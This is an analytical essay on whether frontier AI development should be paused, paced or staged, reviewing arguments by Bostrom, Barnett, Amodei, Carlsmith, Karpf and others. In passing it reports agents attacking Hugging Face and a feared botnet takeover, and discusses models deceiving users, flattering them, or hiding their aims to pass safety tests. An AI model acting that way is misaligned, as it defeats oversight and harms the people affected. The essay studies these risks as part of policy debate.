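Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more people would die if a safe superintelligence were delayed. But they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, and they argue that rushing wouldn't help the people who are dying now because "superintelligence kills exactly the same people."

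How much this objection reduces the expected number of lives lost to delay depends on the risk. If a launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would lose about 3 million expected lives instead of 55 million, because most of the patients would have died either way. At a 10% risk, the loss would still be about 50 million. The objection is very strong for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, but it only slightly reduces the loss for someone who thinks the danger is modest.

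They recommend three other ways to help the sick: ordinary medical research, specialised AI, and preserving people's brains after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The first two could deliver some of the benefits sooner without superintelligence. Preservation would be very valuable if it worked, since the people preserved would then lose little from even a long delay, but nobody has yet revived a preserved person.

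Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods already preserve enough for a future revival, but he notes that hardly anyone uses them. He is more hopeful about drugs that slow ageing, which people would accept more readily. Progress on these drugs has been slow, but he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

By his own calculations, such drugs would justify a longer pause. In one scenario, developers could launch the AI immediately, but with a 50% risk of catastrophe. At today's death rates, the best pause is 1.3 years. If new medicine gave people a life expectancy of 1,400 years before the launch, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 if people also discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%. Even before any improvement arrived, people could justify waiting decades for safer AI if they were confident that the rate of age-related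 decline would fall by 90% within five years.

Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. His main results assume it won't happen, so they probably understate how long the best delay would be, but nobody knows by how much. The omission matters for a freeze on general AI that exempts specialised medical AI, because such a freeze might lower the death rate while it lasted, and fewer people would then die during each additional year of waiting.

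### Barnett's case for the near term

Barnett's January 2026 essay defends faster AI mainly for its benefits to people alive today. He rejects *Astronomical Waste* as a guide to AI policy partly because nobody can predict the consequences of a decision over billions of years. Even with plenty of data, experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years. He argues that governments shouldn't impose large and fairly certain losses on billions of people for the sake of such distant effects.

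He also distinguishes an AI catastrophe from an asteroid that ends all complex life. An AI that killed humanity could build its own civilisation and spread through space. The eight billion deaths would be a disaster, but intelligent life would continue. He therefore thinks we should compare the people AI might kill with those it might save. He answers the objection that machines might not be conscious by arguing that nothing about biology makes it the only possible source of moral value.

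This doesn't fully answer people who care what kind of civilisation survives. One of Barnett's readers points out that conscious machines might still have values that most people would find worthless or cruel, and adds that some long-term effects are easier to predict than others. Someone watching the first humans evolve could not have foreseen much about modern life, but might have guessed that chimpanzees would be worse off.

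Future generations can also matter a great deal even if we look only a century ahead. At something like recent birth rates, more than ten billion people will be born in that time. If their lives count equally, extinction is more than twice as bad as it is on the person-affecting view. A year's delay would then be justified if it cut the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, rather than about 0.7.

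Barnett would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both answers agree with the simple calculation, in which a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.7 points and a ten-year delay if it cuts the risk by a little under seven. He says that nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing during a ten-year delay. At current rates the total would be closer to 600 million, but that wouldn't change his answer.

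He opposes a pause because he thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that waiting would hardly reduce it. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them, found problems and fixed them. He argues that AI is improving in the same way, and in January he saw no evidence that models were only pretending to be well behaved. He also starts from a presumption of liberty, and doubts that a much more cautious Industrial Revolution would have left people better off.

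The comparison with aeroplanes works best for failures people can survive. Investigators can study a crash and change the next aircraft, but nobody could learn from an AI system that killed everyone. Another reader notes that people also need time to adapt, so faster progress makes it harder to learn from experience. Events since January also weaken the case for Barnett's optimism. The attack on Hugging Face shows that companies can lose control of agents during ordinary work, though it doesn't prove that models hide their aims. METR has since judged that Anthropic's evidence can't confidently rule out misalignment.

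Barnett could be right that a pause would achieve little if researchers spent it theorising about systems they couldn't test. In Bostrom's basic model, when waiting brings no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk. But if researchers used the pause to test existing models and fix the problems they found, they would gain much of the practical learning that Barnett values, before a stronger system made mistakes harder to correct.

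## The case for staged development

Researchers can learn from the models they have without racing to build the next ones. Under staged development, companies would keep building stronger AI, but take each step only after meeting safety conditions. Pacing slows progress without setting such conditions, and most current proposals combine it with staged development. These proposals would preserve far more of AI's benefits than a freeze if companies can meet the conditions, but they would make people safer only if someone used the extra time well.

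### The employees' statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have signed, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

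This is a much smaller request than a slowdown. Someone could sign it while thinking AI should advance at full speed today, which may help explain why so many people from rival companies agreed on it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the idea works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

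The signatories work for companies that profit from fast progress, so their warning is more than marketing. However, a rule that slowed all companies equally might also protect the leading ones from newer competitors.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

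His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
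3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Training would continue under all three steps, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the danger if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical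 levels of capability.

This is an answer to Patel's question, "Pause to do what?" It could also become an excuse for endless delay, because in a few years today's models may look like bacteria too, and someone could always argue for waiting for the next ones. Amodei's case is stronger than that because current models already misbehave in ways researchers can study, as in the Hugging Face attack.

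Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, but in his second essay he adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

### Five principles and a two-week wait

That essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally.

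Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks Amodei asserts without arguing that careful work can make the risks very small.

Anthropic has begun to follow part of the plan voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

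Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In that comparison, Amodei seemed to be offering to slow to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. Häggström now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

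The table shows how much the length of the wait matters. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. We also assume, with an invented figure, that a company trains a new frontier model every three months.

| Wait after each model | Share of the time between models | Most it could add over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 12 weeks |
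| 60 days | 66% | About 12 months |
| 90 days | 99% | About 18 months |

The legal version could therefore provide something like the extra year Amodei hopes for, while Anthropic's experiment could not. The real delays would be shorter, because the company could keep doing research with older models during the wait. The wait would also let safety researchers use each new model before anyone used it to build a stronger one. With a 90-day wait, a model could contribute almost nothing to its immediate successor.

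A short delay also gives up few of AI's benefits. By a simple calculation, a year's delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, so a six-week delay would need to cut it by less than 0.1 points. Shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests investors didn't expect the pledge to do much damage to its business, although share prices move for many reasons.

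### How far governments and rivals have followed

By the evening of the day Amodei's first essay appeared, the heads of three rival companies, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed with him, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies would buy more slowly if they slowed down. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal that weekend.

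On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The Accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), but the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

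Amodei sees the Accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. The Accord is much weaker support for slowing down, since a company can pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as possible. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump also backed more data centres when he unveiled the Accord.

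International coordination has hardly begun. Amodei welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't slow AI development. He also wants to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking cooperation, and China may not see the two goals as compatible.

In June the American government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This shows that a government can act quickly to hold back finished models, although limiting how companies use them internally would be harder.

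### What the time could buy

Amodei wants to use the extra time mainly for alignment research. Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to do this research alone, and hopes that AI will do much of it. He argues that the amount of time available matters even with AI's help.

The best evidence for this hope comes from a test at Anthropic, in which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, August 2026). The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

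That is impressive, but the agents could measure whether each method worked, which alignment researchers often can't do. If a model hides its aims well enough to pass the tests, its developers may not know there is anything to fix. The experiment also used small models, and the same methods may not work on a model far more capable than the people testing it.

AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored close to chance and one below it.

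For now, AI could do a lot of alignment work quickly if people chose the right problems and checked the answers. Better models don't make people much faster at either task, which makes extra calendar time more valuable. But an extra year would help much less if companies kept their best researchers working on new capabilities.

### Building the brakes

Carlsmith calls slowing or stopping AI for safety "capability restraint". He thinks the case for being able to do this is stronger than the case for any particular halt, and compares the ability to a car's brakes. If companies don't have enough time for safety work before the next stage, they may build something that destroys humanity. People who accept that companies could run short of time but reject any restraint are in effect planning to die if that happens.

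Carlsmith wants the restraints to continue at every level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission for the next one. A single pause would not be enough if the race then resumed as before. He compares his proposal to a responsible scaling policy, a company's rules for which safeguards it must have before developing more capable AI. Regulators could adjust the standards as they learned more, and might accept a somewhat less certain safety case if an unapproved project was catching up. That flexibility makes sense, but it would give every company a reason to exaggerate its rivals' progress.

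At home, he would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a system met clear standards. He thinks developers should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He is less hopeful about getting countries to agree, but he argues that people often exaggerate the incentive to race. His example gives the following chances of extinction for a country deciding what to do:

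| | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes and builds superintelligence first | 50% | 50% |
| Your country waits | 60% | 10% |

Each side is safer doing what its rival does, whether that is rushing or waiting. Self-interest could therefore lead each side to keep an agreement to wait, if it trusted the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does.

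If q is the probability that the rival waits, a country that waits faces an extinction risk of (60 − 50q)%, which is below 50% when q is above 0.2. On these invented numbers, even a fairly distrustful government should wait if it cares only about survival. A government that also fears living under its rival's rule would need more confidence that the rival will wait, and one that doesn't believe in the danger would rush anyway.

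Carlsmith also estimates the harm from delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he thinks a delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

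Carlsmith grants that restraint has serious drawbacks. A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere could have too much power over everyone else. A badly designed agreement could let authoritarian governments overtake democracies, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Other dangers may grow during a slowdown, for example if existing AI gives more people the ability to make biological weapons. That last possibility is a reason to keep any pause short, but he notes that it is also a reason to pause earlier, before such abilities have spread.

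He therefore criticises advocates who would stop AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly waiting would reduce it. For the same reason, demanding a formal proof of safety could do more harm than good. He accepts that as people learn more, the best available choice might even be to continue despite a significant risk of misalignment. His critics could reply that companies under commercial pressure will reach that conclusion too easily.

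### When to use the brakes

People who want to stop as soon as possible expect stopping to get harder. AI that can do most human jobs will be worth so much money that companies will lobby hard against a halt. It will also speed up research on capabilities, perhaps more than research on safety, because capability gains are easier to measure. If a few people with a strong model can do the work of a large laboratory, inspectors will have more trouble finding secret projects. And a company close to building superintelligence will have to choose between a certain loss of profit and the risk of a catastrophe that may never happen, which makes it easy to believe that the danger is small.

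If AI takes many people's jobs, however, the public may demand a halt that no government would consider now. Waiting for that anger is risky, because it might come too late or produce a law about jobs that does little for safety. Grace thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little. She also worries little about badly designed rules, because she expects they would often only slow AI down by accident.

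The alternative is to save most of the delay for the moment just before AI becomes extremely dangerous, when researchers can study the systems that matter most. Bostrom's models favour a late pause for this reason. Alexander applies the idea to companies in the fallback he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded companies stay ahead and then pause together. As Vitalik Buterin summarises it, they would spend the pause making one AI safe, and release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies caught up.

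*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander repeats that he would prefer a global pause and accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that if careful companies stop now, they give up the best remaining chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calls the need for a fallback Alexander's strongest point, but expects that reasonable calls for companies to stop would help the fallback too.

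Plan C depends on having a lead. Decker argues that companies need one to take precautions that put them at a disadvantage, such as closer monitoring or delays when something looks risky, and that a pause now would let trailing companies catch up. But the lead may already be too small. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use at the critical point. If the risk fell at a rate of 70% a year, as it does at the start of the late pause in Bostrom's most detailed model, one month would remove only about a tenth of it, and four months about a third.

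Buterin bases his objection to Plan C on an idea from Alexander's own earlier writing, that good people should prefer methods, such as honest argument, that work better for them than for bad people. Racing ahead works equally well for anyone, so if every company that thought itself responsible followed Plan C, they would all race.

A promise to pause later may also be hard to keep. Irving points out that a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. A company that paused now could define the pause to suit its own teams, and resume training if nobody followed. Such a pause is easier to organise than a treaty, but the company would still have to judge whether its rivals had done enough.

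A staged plan can avoid part of this dispute, because governments can build the means of slowing AI before they agree on how much to use them. They could require short waits today and longer ones as models approach the critical level. Amodei argues that researchers can already learn plenty from today's models, which also weakens the case for saving all the delay until the end. A staged plan can't rely on the late pause alone, especially if the leading company is only a few weeks ahead.

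### Critics of pausing and pacing

Leicht thinks a pause would set safety back even if catastrophe is the only concern. He considers the present situation unusually lucky. Companies are already using most of the available computing power, so there is little overhang. Several private companies compete at the frontier, which gives the public and governments some influence over them, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Stopping would "reshuffle the deck", and the industry that emerged afterwards might be harder to govern.

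Leicht also doubts that safety advocates would get the pause they want. It could pass Congress only with support from people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and most of those groups have bigger lobbies than safety advocates do. Politicians rushing before an election might pass the domestic ban and leave the international agreement for later. He thinks that would be the worst version, because AI development would restart outside the democracies, where their voters and activists would have little influence over it.

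This is a good argument against a hasty American moratorium, but a weaker one against pacing. Leicht wrote before Amodei's essays, and his plan resembles the first half of Amodei's. He would start with transparency, safety reports and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent assessment, and finally use what the assessors learned to design narrow rules. He and Amodei disagree mainly over whether the law should limit the speed of development before those lessons are available.

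One of his political claims also no longer holds. In the spring he saw no moderates ready to propose a milder version of the pause, but by the autumn the heads of several leading AI companies were proposing one.

Ravi Kumar S opposes even the gentler version in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026). Kumar became chief executive of Cognizant, which helps other businesses install and run software, in 2023. Cognizant has a commercial interest in the outcome, though it's not obvious which side that interest favours. Better models create more work for it, but slower progress might persuade hesitant customers to stop waiting and install the models they can already buy.

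Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that AI companies are in a dangerous race but objects to letting them decide how to slow it. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. At the time, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring its competitors to adopt tests and audits it already uses.

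Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the staff they work beside, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company they are meant to check. If the AI industry pays them equally well, they may be reluctant to criticise it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

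METR's record so far gives some support to both sides. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, which is more control than any bank should have over its supervisor. Yet METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, and Anthropic let it publish the review. One company's good behaviour doesn't show what would happen at another, or after a finding that threatened billions of dollars in sales.

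In his November essay, Amodei answers part of Karpf's criticism by calling for the law to require evaluators and for companies to remain liable in court. Answering the rest would require the government to choose and pay the evaluators and let them stop a training run. Someone other than the companies would also have to decide how long each wait should be.

### Which premises count against a staged plan

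The first premise, that most of AI's benefits need more capable systems, is a reason to prefer staged development to a freeze. It counts against a staged plan only because the benefits would arrive later. On the simple calculation for people alive today, a delay of one or two years would have to cut the risk by roughly 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks today's risk is below 1% would probably doubt that a delay could cut it by that much.

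Premises 2 and 3 also become much weaker. Hackers could still misuse existing models, but staged development would delay stronger attacks as well as the protections that need stronger AI. A staged plan could favour defenders by letting them use each new model for a few months before its general release. It would do little about open-weight models from developers who refused to take part.

Premise 4, that a halt would last long enough to lose the benefits, matters if a company can't pass one of the stages. A rule that demands proof that an AI isn't scheming could in effect become a freeze, even if nobody intended one. Carlsmith's approach reduces this danger by comparing the risk of continuing with what would be lost by waiting. A company can therefore get permission without proving that its model is perfectly safe, but regulators will sometimes approve a model that is still dangerous.

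The fifth premise, that the new dangers are smaller than the gains, is harder to avoid, because a staged plan still leads to more powerful AI. If that AI carries a small risk that safety research can't reduce much, delay achieves little and Barnett's case for speed is stronger. If the risk is large and careful testing could miss it, staged development only slows Häggström's driver on the way to the canyon. Staged development is most attractive when the danger is serious but a year or two of work would remove much of it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's safeguards suggest that the danger could be serious. The automated researchers' success with ten measurable failures gives some hope that time would help, but it is much weaker evidence about failures nobody yet knows how to measure.
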